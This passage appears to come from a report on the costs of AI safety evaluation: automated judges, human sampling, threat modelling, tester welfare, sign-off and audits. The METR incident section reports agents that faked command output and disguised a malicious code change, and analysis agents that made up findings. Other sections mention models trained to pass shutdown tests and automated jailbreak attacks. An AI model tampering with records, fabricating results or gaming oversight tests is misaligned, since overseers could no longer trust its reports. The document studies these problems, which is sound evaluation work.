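The difference matters when interpreting Choi and colleagues' experiments, which look discouraging. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairings on each of two benchmarks. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 pairings on the text benchmark and in none on the benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. GPT-5.5's answers were mostly correct,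 so a judge could score well by accepting nearly all of them, but its verdicts would then give little information about how many were wrong. With prediction-powered inference, λ would have fallen towards zero in such a case, and the payer would have lost little beyond the judge's fees.

### How accurate automated judges are

Studies usually report how often a judge agrees with people, together with Cohen's κ, which removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

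*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

κ measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters because failures are usually rare. If 10% of answers are unsafe, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 90% of the time but has a κ of 0. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from two companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses, but their κ on unsafe compliance was only 0.67.

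In recent studies, automated judges have mostly agreed well with human annotators. The highest agreement comes from *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with two human annotators on 95% and 96% of 100 examples (κ of 0.90 and 0.92). Its task was easier than most judging tasks because it compared each response with a written summary of the unsafe answer. It also returned no label for 5% of the 6,920 responses, and the researchers counted those as not matching the summary, which can only lower the measured failure rate.

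Without such a reference, κ between judge and human labels is typically 0.7 to 0.9. *Single Canonical Prompts* reports 0.86 on 185 English, Chinese and mixed-language responses, and *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.81 to 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports 0.71 and *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports 0.71 to 0.74, each on fewer than a hundred items. In these last two papers, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, so a better judge might not have scored much higher.

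Automated judges that agree with people at similar rates can err in opposite directions. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 outputs (κ of 0.81). It missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe outputs but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, often because the topic sounded dangerous. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge agreed with people on 86.7% of 270 responses, but it missed 26 subtle harms and raised about 10 false alarms. The paper describes this as missing one violation in ten, but it divides the 26 by all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed more than one in eight of them.

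These samples contain a far higher share of unsafe answers than ordinary use does, which makes the judge look more reliable than it would be in practice. If the *SARSteer* judge kept the same error rates on a chatbot whose answers are 10% unsafe, its κ would fall from 0.81 to 0.55. At 1% unsafe it would be 0.11, because false alarms would far outnumber real failures. The next table compares the hypothetical judge from the cost example with the *SARSteer* judge, showing the largest share of human labels that each could save if its own labels were free.

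| Truly unsafe | Hypothetical judge flags | Labels saved | *SARSteer* judge flags | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 66% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% | 4% | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 3% | 14% | 1% |

The *SARSteer* judge's uncorrected rate would be more than twice the true figure in the top row and about 140 times the true figure in the bottom row. In the earlier example, correcting it at a 10% failure rate would cost about $11,800, which is still well below $18,000. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, neither judge saves enough to matter, and the methods for rare failures described earlier are a better choice.

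Attacks on a model make its outputs harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most pessimistic of the recent studies, compared specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four open-weight models under attack. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges' overall accuracy was between 51% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and tested model, so good accuracy on one combination did little to predict accuracy on another.

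The figure is probably too low for judges in general. People labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges were also older and smaller than those a developer would use now. But better judges will still raise some false alarms, and these matter more when an attack makes many attempts. One of the attacks in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the replies. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms over 10,000 harmless replies. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Anyone who pays per successful automated attack should have people check a sample of the successes.

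A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Small judges can also disagree often with one another. The three in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), the largest with 27 billion parameters, all agreed on only about 22% of outputs across a mixture of safety and general benchmarks. Payers should therefore test a judge on their own material, separately for each category of harm, and can use the human sample to do so at no extra cost.

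### Choosing which answers people read

So far people have labelled answers chosen at random. They could learn more by labelling those that are hard for the automated judge to score. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out how to choose these answers without biasing the result.

The automated judge labels every answer and estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. An answer's chance of going to a human rater is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, and the most doubtful answers may always go. To keep the estimate unbiased, each correction counts in inverse proportion to that chance. If an answer had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, a mistake found in the judge's label counts as ten mistakes.

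Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of 9,000 clear answers and 25% of 1,000 unclear ones. The square roots of these error rates are 0.1 and 0.5, so an unclear answer should be five times as likely to go to a person. With 280 human labels, people would read 180 of the clear answers (2%) and 100 of the unclear ones (10%). If a tenth of all answers are unsafe, the variance of the estimate is about 40% lower than with 280 answers chosen at random.

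This is worth doing only if three conditions hold. The judge must be much cheaper than the expensive rater. Its errors must be small compared with the natural variation in the human labels; if the judge is too inaccurate, the formulas assign every answer to the expensive rater. The errors must also be concentrated in answers that the payer can identify beforehand, because otherwise the payer has no basis for choosing which answers to send to the expensive rater.

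In the most successful experiments, the researchers used data from the website Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. To get within about 5 points of the true rate, active choice needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater would have needed alone. It needed about 50% on a version of the data restricted to the easiest and hardest comparisons. However, both raters were models. The expensive one was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which voted ten times on each comparison, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict those votes. A small model may well imitate a larger model better than it imitates a human expert such as a toxicologist.

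The researchers had also taken the settings for these experiments from comparisons between other models. When they had to spend the first 200 labels on learning the settings, the gains were smaller. On a question-answering task with real human labels, active choice was only slightly better than sending a fixed share of answers to people at random, because the judge's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. The random version still beat human labels alone in every experiment. A payer new to the method should probably start there:

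*share to send to people = √((c_L ÷ c_H) × e ÷ (θ(1 − θ) − e))*

*e* is the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree. If that share is 4%, people should read about 1 answer in 35 at the prices given earlier. The labels from that first round show whether the judge's errors are concentrated enough to justify actively choosing which answers people read in the next round.

The estimate of doubt can come from a model other than the judge. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, found that a different model was usually better at spotting labelling errors than the model that had made them, though they worked with older models and ordinary training data. Choi and colleagues use no judge and instead group answers by the tested model's stated confidence. When they spread 200 human labels over the groups in proportion to group size, their estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was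 off by 2.46 points on average, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Labelling the same number of answers from every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the labels went to the small groups, which held few of the answers.

### Where the correction fails

Severe failures may be missing from the human sample. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 gives a usable route to serious harm. The 14,000 answers in the example would contain about 14 of these, but a random sample of 313 has a 73% chance of containing none. If the judge misses them too, the estimate for severe failures is zero. If one turns up in the sample, the estimate jumps to about 0.3%, three times the true rate. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but that is little help to a payer who runs it once. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no severe failures in a sample of 313 shows only that their rate is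 probably below 1%. The payer should report severe failures separately from the overall rate and have people read every answer that the judge marks as possibly severe, as well as the random sample.

Using the automated judge's confidence to choose which answers people review can make severe failures easier to miss. If the judge is confidently wrong about a severe failure, that answer has a very small chance of reaching a person. Giving every answer a minimum chance of review reduces this risk, but uses more human labels on answers that look safe.

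The human labels can also be wrong. The correction moves the estimate towards the rate the reviewers would have found if they had labelled all 14,000 answers. If they overlook a fifth of the unsafe ones and make no other mistakes, the estimate will settle at 8% instead of 10%, and buying more labels will only make the 8% look more certain. Even the two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had an agreement of only κ = 0.69.

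*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from outside safety. Trained assessors and GPT-4o judged whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. When an independent assessor rechecked 537 cases, mostly to settle disagreements, the new labels agreed better with GPT-4o (κ of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07), though both figures are low. The study also suggests that reviewers should work without seeing the automated judge's label. People matched GPT-4o on 56% of cases when they started from scratch and on 72% when they saw its answer first. The two sets of judgements covered different topics, which may explain part of the gap, but reviewers who lean towards the judge's label will miss errors they were meant to catch.

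A judge may share the tested model's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both. A chatbot that doesn't recognise a laboratory step as dangerous may describe it freely, and a judge with the same gap will pass the answer. Human review of a random sample corrects for this if the reviewers have the knowledge the judge lacks, but only because the sample includes answers the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged outputs, on the expectation that nearly all the others would be safe, so its data can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed.

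Adding more judges helps less than expected. In the same study, judges were sometimes nearly unanimous about a behaviour and still wrong. When all the other judges misjudged an output, the remaining one was right only 17% to 30% of the time, far below its usual accuracy. Using a judge from a different company than the tested model is a cheap precaution, but agreement between the two companies' models is weak evidence that either is right.

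Finally, a judge's error rates can change when the tested model does, so rates measured on one release may be wrong for the next. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 3% of the old model's safe answers, but the new model discusses risks more openly and the judge now wrongly flags 6%. A correction based on the old rates would put the share of unsafe answers at 13% when it is actually 10%, and at 4.4% when it is actually 1%. Shen and colleagues show that such a bias remains however much data the payer collects, and that errors in the false-alarm rate matter most when failures are rare.

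They also found a safer way to use knowledge of the judge, which is to limit its error rates to a plausible range calculated from the current model's human labels. The range is wide when there are few labels. In a test on unsafe answers from an older model, this reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, and by more than 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence and had few human labels. The method still requires new human labels for each model. These account for $6,270 of the $6,550 in the cost example, so nearly the full cost recurs with every release.

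## Keeping human effort for new threats and final approval

Better automated judges will need fewer human labels, but it may still be worth reserving human effort for devising threat models at the start of an assessment and approving the release at the end. The arguments for these two jobs are separate, and a funder can accept either one and reject the other. The argument for human threat modelling is based on what automated tools miss, so it would no longer hold if the tools became good enough. Human approval could be justified even if the tools missed nothing, because that argument is about who should be accountable for the release.

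### Why people should devise threat models

The argument has four premises:

1. Automated tests look for failures where their designers have pointed them.
2. Some serious threats lie outside anything the designers have described.
3. An AI model asked to suggest further threats may miss the same ones as the model under test, because developers train their models on similar data and in similar ways.
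4. People who know a field from practice miss different ones.

If all four are true, a funder who spends part of the budget on such people will find threats that more automated testing would miss.

Suppose a field contains 100 serious threats and an automated tool identifies 80 of them. A second tool also identifies 80, but it misses most of the same threats as the first and adds only 5 new ones. An expert identifies 60 of the 100, but her misses are unrelated to the first tool's, so she finds 12 of the 20 it missed. She therefore finds more new threats per dollar than the second tool, as long as she costs less than 2.4 times as much. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many misses the tools share. The automated safety judges described earlier did share many of their errors.

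Tools also depend less on their designers than they used to. In 2024, OpenAI had one model generate requests for illicit advice, such as how to steal a car, and trained another to trick ChatGPT into answering them. However, OpenAI's staff had chosen the category, and the model only supplied examples.

### From expert findings to automated tests

OpenAI's practice at the time largely followed the argument. Its own staff set the first priorities for a campaign, and outside experts then refined or widened them. Staff then turned the best examples into automated tests, so the money spent on each expert finding also helped test later models.

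The tests cover only what the experts thought of, and OpenAI acknowledged that a campaign captures the risks at one moment. It also expected people to need more and more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models. Each expert hour held in reserve may therefore cost more, even if the reserve shrinks.

A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that human experts are needed for the "cold-start", when a field has no data, experience or template to build on, and expected the experts' examples to be used later to train automated tools. On this view, most human effort belongs at the start of each new area of risk, and funders can reduce it once the tools have examples to learn from.

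ARES, a tool that the British company Faculty built with SecureBio, involves an expert at the start and end of the process. Clarke (2026) explains in *Beyond manual red teaming* that the expert first names a topic within biosecurity. The software then writes opening questions, plays the attacker over several turns, and scores each conversation for qualities such as accuracy, detail and the model's willingness to help. Questions that led to high scores shape the next batch. The expert can then filter the conversations by score and take over any of them at any point.

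Seven biologists from SecureBio attacked two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, both with ARES and by hand through an ordinary chat window. They generated hundreds of conversations with ARES, compared with a median of five per session by hand, though some manual conversations ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, most consistently for willingness. Manual testing was still better for creative exploration and for questions that needed subtle judgement. Faculty was testing its own product on a small group, and Clarke notes that the set-up may have raised some of the scores.

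The tool saves experts time on asking questions, but they still lack time to read all the answers. Clarke reports that experts sometimes have as little as 10 hours to explore a whole field of misuse. Ten ARES runs of 40 conversations each, the number used in the experiment, would produce 400 conversations, which would take about 33 hours to read at five minutes each. An expert with 10 hours will probably read the conversations with the highest scores, although the biologists had mixed trust in the scoring. As with screening after release, reading a small random sample of the rest would help show what the software underrates.

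### When people have to be the test subjects

Some threat models involve claims about people that can't be tested just by talking to a chatbot. Anthropic's CB-1, for example, concerns what someone with basic technical training could do with a model's help. A benchmark can measure whether the model gives the right procedure, but not whether a novice could carry it out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who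 had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

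Leading models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but those scores did not reliably predict what novices could do. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Expert opinion was also a poor guide. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both rates and expected a large benefit from AI that the trial did not find. This weakens the argument for human threat modelling, because the people best placed to describe a threat may still be wrong about how serious it is. The budget therefore has to include some way of testing the threat models that experts devise.

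Trials like this are expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At a hypothetical $25 an hour, their time would cost about $566,000, not counting laboratory space, materials or staff. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would need roughly 250 people in each group, or more than three times as many participants in total as this one had.

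Eight weeks is also longer than any pre-release access period mentioned earlier. A developer or funder would therefore have to run such a trial between releases and judge how far the result applies to a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

### Whether AI systems can supply the ideas

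AI systems now do some research that used to need experienced people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed methods, tried them and built on one another's results. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the ten behaviours.

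The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours. At $4 an hour for each of five agents, that time cost $128 in model usage, plus the cost of the training hardware. At the study's rate of $150 an hour for a researcher, a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea improved the result without failing the check on general ability.

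The comparison favours the agents because they could keep revising their methods while the people had one attempt, and because the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. More importantly for a safety assessor, the agents were fixing failures that people had already identified, and they had benchmarks for checking whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues describe a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. They acknowledge that the agents would have "nothing to hill-climb against" if the failure were unknown.

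*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the related danger that automated research may look convincing but contain errors that both people and agents miss. A list of 50 plausible threats can look complete even if it omits the one that matters, and no score will show that it is missing.

Tools may still learn to find new threats. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the failures of each generation of AI from information about earlier ones. A payer could compare such a model with human experts by giving both the same information about an old system, asking each for a list of threats, and checking the lists against what later went wrong. The comparison would be fair only if the experts hadn't heard of those later failures and the model hadn't been trained on them. If the model did as well as the experts, the payer would have good reason to shrink the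 human reserve.

### Three investigators and a thousand pages of AI analysis

In the investigation that followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a few people had to rely on AI for work that is hard to check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and used roughly $400,000 worth.

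The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all.

The three investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI, asked for more data when they saw gaps, interviewed nine of the company's researchers, and read selected messages and passages. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the transcripts for particular behaviours, sorted the messages, reconstructed the order of events, and wrote well over a thousand pages. If all three investigators had worked 12 hours a day on site at $150 an hour, their time there would have cost about $32,000, less than a tenth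 of the computing bill.

METR says the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to catch these errors and expect that others remain. They believe a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

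The agents' work was difficult to check because individual messages made little sense out of context, and the agents' reports were long, hard to follow and often did not highlight the main findings. At two minutes a page, reading a thousand pages would take 33 hours, not including time to check claims against the transcripts. The agents ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, but the investigators did not have time to use much of the analysis from three of them. The investigators concluded that they had deferred substantially to the agents.

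Some of the delegated work was much easier to check. For instance, the agents estimated when each action took place, and their estimates were within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. A person can compare times quickly, but has to read the underlying transcript to judge whether a summary describes it fairly. A payer with limited time from human reviewers should therefore use more of it to check summaries than to check facts that a small sample can verify.

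The investigation also offers some evidence of shared blind spots. GPT-5.6 Sol did the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the incident were the same model. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to some code. When the investigators asked another GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR had no specific evidence that the analysis agents had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had. Nobody repeated the analysis with a different model, so it is unclear how much using the same model contributed to these problems.

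The agents' searches missed cases even when they targeted roughly the right behaviour. An early search for deception did not detect that agents in the incident had faked command output in their own transcripts. After later analysis found some examples, the investigators added a search specifically for tampering. It led them to at least 96 affected transcripts, though they also found several cases it had missed.

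The investigators learned of the successful tampering only because they had more time than originally planned. The first visit was supposed to be the only one, and the 285 or so transcripts available during the first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. They learned of the tampering on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a nearly complete set. METR says a similar investigation without AI would still have been completely infeasible in the time available, so the realistic alternative was to examine far less of the evidence.

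### The limits of human testers

Human testers vary in their results and in what they explore. Two-fifths of those who tried the Crucible challenges never solved one, and Clarke observes that two experts who start from the same question can soon be exploring different things. This variation makes it hard to know what a testing campaign has covered or to compare one model with another.

The same variation can help a payer estimate how many threats are missing. Suppose two experts work separately, one listing 12 threats and the other 10, with 6 on both lists, so that together they have found 16. If their choices are independent, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, so they have probably missed about 4. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Experts with similar training tend to list the same threats, which makes the estimate too low, so it helps to choose people from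 different backgrounds.

Testing can also harm the testers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from content moderation, in which people mostly look at material made by others. A tester may have to play a violent extremist or an abuser for hours to get a model to produce harmful material. Testers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep.

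Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants showed signs of stress although they knew she was not real, and weaker signs when they communicated with her only by text. There is less direct evidence about AI testers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on them. Testers in one Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

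Pendse and colleagues argue that employers are responsible for this hazard, as they are for other workplace hazards, and look to actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators for protective practices. Protecting testers takes time as well as money. A tester who spends only half of each 40-hour week on distressing role-play will need four weeks instead of two to complete 80 hours of it.

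Automation can reduce testers' exposure to harmful content by generating the repetitive material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for using it to protect testers' well-being and expertise. But a tool that selects the most harmful conversations for human review, as ARES is meant to, can leave people with fewer but, on average, more harmful cases. For material such as sexual abuse or graphic violence, a payer should limit the hours each person spends reviewing, even when the tool has selected more cases.

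### Why people should sign off

The argument for human sign-off has different premises:

1. Tests can estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.
2. No estimate settles how much risk is acceptable, or who should bear it.
3. Anyone who makes that decision for other people should have to explain it, and should face consequences if they made it carelessly.
4. An AI model cannot be dismissed, pay damages or answer to a court.

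Named people should decide whether to release an AI system, however good the tests are. Suppose every available test indicates that a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone carry out a deadly attack. The developer's customers would gain from the release, while most of the possible victims would have had no say in it. More testing might make the estimate more precise, but someone would still have to decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

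People could set the limits in advance and let software apply them. This is sensible for routine updates, and people would still be accountable for the limits they set. It works less well when an assessment finds a new kind of failure, because nobody will have set a limit for it. Human sign-off is therefore most useful for releases that substantially change the model, its safeguards or its uses.

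A more practical objection is that sign-off can become a formality. The people who approve a release usually see a summary of the evidence, much of which automated tools may have produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People with this bias may accept wrong advice or overlook problems that the system did not flag.

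Professional experience does not always prevent people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

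The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts estimating how much of a tissue sample was tumour. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their verdict to agree with the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of the 560. Time pressure, which release reviewers often face too, did not make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

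The effort required to disagree also affects human review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each one they rejected. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, while performance bonuses had no consistent effect. A release process could have the same problem if approving a release takes only a signature but delaying it requires a ten-page justification.

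Other evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts worked in their own field. People who approve releases have a stake in the result, but few are experts in every subject the evidence covers. A security specialist, for example, may have to read a summary of biological tests. None of these experiments involved a decision to release an AI model, so although they suggest ways sign-off might fail, they don't measure how often it does.

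Having staff rewrite the automated summary would not necessarily help. The paper on medical imaging cites a study in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not people thought it came from an AI. Having people decide for themselves before they see the recommendation is more promising, and research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that it reduces over-reliance. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, though they help when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. For a release, each reviewer could read some of the original evidence and write down a provisional decision before opening the summary.

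### Hours, time and the power to delay

Developers need to reserve expert hours for new threats, or reviewing the output of automated tools can use them up. Suppose a developer has 200 expert hours for an assessment, and each conversation that its tool flags takes 20 minutes to review. If the tool flags 300 conversations, review takes 100 hours and leaves 100 for new threats. If a better tool flags 600, review takes all 200. The developer should therefore set aside hours for threat modelling first, and have experts review only a sample of the flagged conversations if the remaining hours don't cover them all. Final approval needs reserved hours too, because reviewers with one afternoon to read a thousand pages can do little except trust the summary.

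Experts also have to work early enough to affect the release decision. If they need two weeks to explore a field, and staff need another week to turn a new threat into a test, run it and read the results, the experts must start at least three weeks before the decision. They can begin on an unfinished version of the model, then check their main findings on the final one. An expert who starts three days before release can report a new threat, but staff won't have time to find out how serious it is.

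Finally, the people who sign off need the power to delay the release without first proving that the model is dangerous, because often they will want a delay when nobody has had time to find out. A developer can check whether these reviewers are exercising judgement by occasionally planting a known error in the evidence and seeing whether they catch it. Counting past delays is less informative, since reviewers who have never delayed a release may have seen only good models. The release plan also needs slack. If a two-week delay would break a contract or miss a publicly announced date, the reviewers will be under pressure to approve the model whatever they find.

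## What external auditors add and who pays them

The people who approve a release can explain their decision to the public, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for the evidence behind it. External auditors check that evidence, and cost per finding is a poor measure of the value of their work.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software would catch an AI agent sabotaging the company's code. There is a 5% chance that the claim is badly wrong, and an unnoticed error would cost $50 million on average, so the expected loss without an audit is $2.5 million. An audit costs $450,000 and has a 50% chance of catching such an error. Staff who know auditors are coming also check their work more carefully, which lowers the chance of an error to 3%. With the audit, the expected loss is 3% × 50% × $50 million, or $750,000.

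The audit therefore costs $450,000 and saves $1.75 million. But it catches an error only 1.5% of the time, so each finding costs an average of $30 million. More than half of the saving comes from the staff's extra care, which produces no findings. These numbers are invented, and the effect on staff is the hardest to estimate, but the audit would save $1.25 million even without that effect.

### Claims that testing alone cannot settle

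A tester can establish that a model lets people shut it down when they ask, but the developer may have trained the model to do well on that kind of test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of the research group Palisade Research has explained that outsiders can tell whether this has happened only with access to material such as training data and evaluation logs, which companies are reluctant to show.

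Auditors can also guard against judging a whole company by one well-tested product. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and describes several ways to make it. A public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal version has much wider permissions. The developer may loosen a filter after the test, so the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when it runs as an agent using tools over many hours. A company with a well-protected public service may secure its model weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

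A developer has some reason not to look hard for serious failures in models that only its own researchers use, because finding one would slow their work and few outsiders would hear of it if nobody looked. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* concentrates on such questions. It proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether training may have hidden evidence of worse behaviour, and whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

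Disputes about past incidents also create a need for outsiders who have seen the records. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, says the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Until the case produces evidence, the public can do little to check that number or the company's account.

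External auditors can provide some of this value without repeating the developer's work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors reviewed its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained the model to be dangerous, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organisations have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so the assessors read the methods and results over several weeks and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and gave reasons for rejecting others. The review improved the experiment and cost far less than running it again, though it could not have caught fabricated results.

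### What an audit costs, step by step

Before an external audit starts, senior people at both the company and the auditor have to spend time agreeing on its scope. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI and METR also planned a broad assessment of the company's monitoring, but thezvi reports that they had not yet agreed what it would cover.

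In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, the contract terms and any results obtained from an unreleased model count as the company's confidential information, and assessors need written approval before they publish. METR (2026) notes in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that developers and evaluators usually negotiate such contracts individually and in confidence, so one auditor's lawyers learn little from another's. Standard terms would save money on legal work and make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

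The developer has to give auditors access without exposing its secrets. It can give them monitored laptops, have them work on its premises, or show the most sensitive material to only a few members of the team. The auditors also need to keep their tests private, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Secure computing environments that protect both sides are still at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

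Learning how the company's systems work may be the largest hidden cost. METR's chief executive, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, says that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. Auditors who don't understand those details cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. A developer can reduce the cost by writing instructions once and giving them to every auditor. OpenAI gave METR a set-up guide for its Codex coding agent. Even so, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed two more visits than planned, although they were experienced.

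Testing costs the same as elsewhere in computing power and expert hours, but developer staff must also spend time answering questions. The last expense is agreeing on what can be published. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but OpenAI can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. Each disputed sentence may therefore require more evidence or another exchange between lawyers.

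### Why very small audits are poor value

Most of these costs hardly depend on how much testing follows. Suppose an auditor spends $20,000 on scoping, $30,000 on legal terms, $40,000 on secure access, $40,000 on learning the systems and $20,000 on settling the published report. That makes $150,000 before any testing. If each week of testing costs $50,000, the budget buys:

*weeks of testing = (budget − fixed cost) ÷ cost per week*

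| Budget | Weeks of testing | Total cost per week of testing |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0 | – |
| $200,000 | 1 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | 3 | $100,000 |
| $600,000 | 9 | $67,000 |
| $1,050,000 | 18 | $58,000 |

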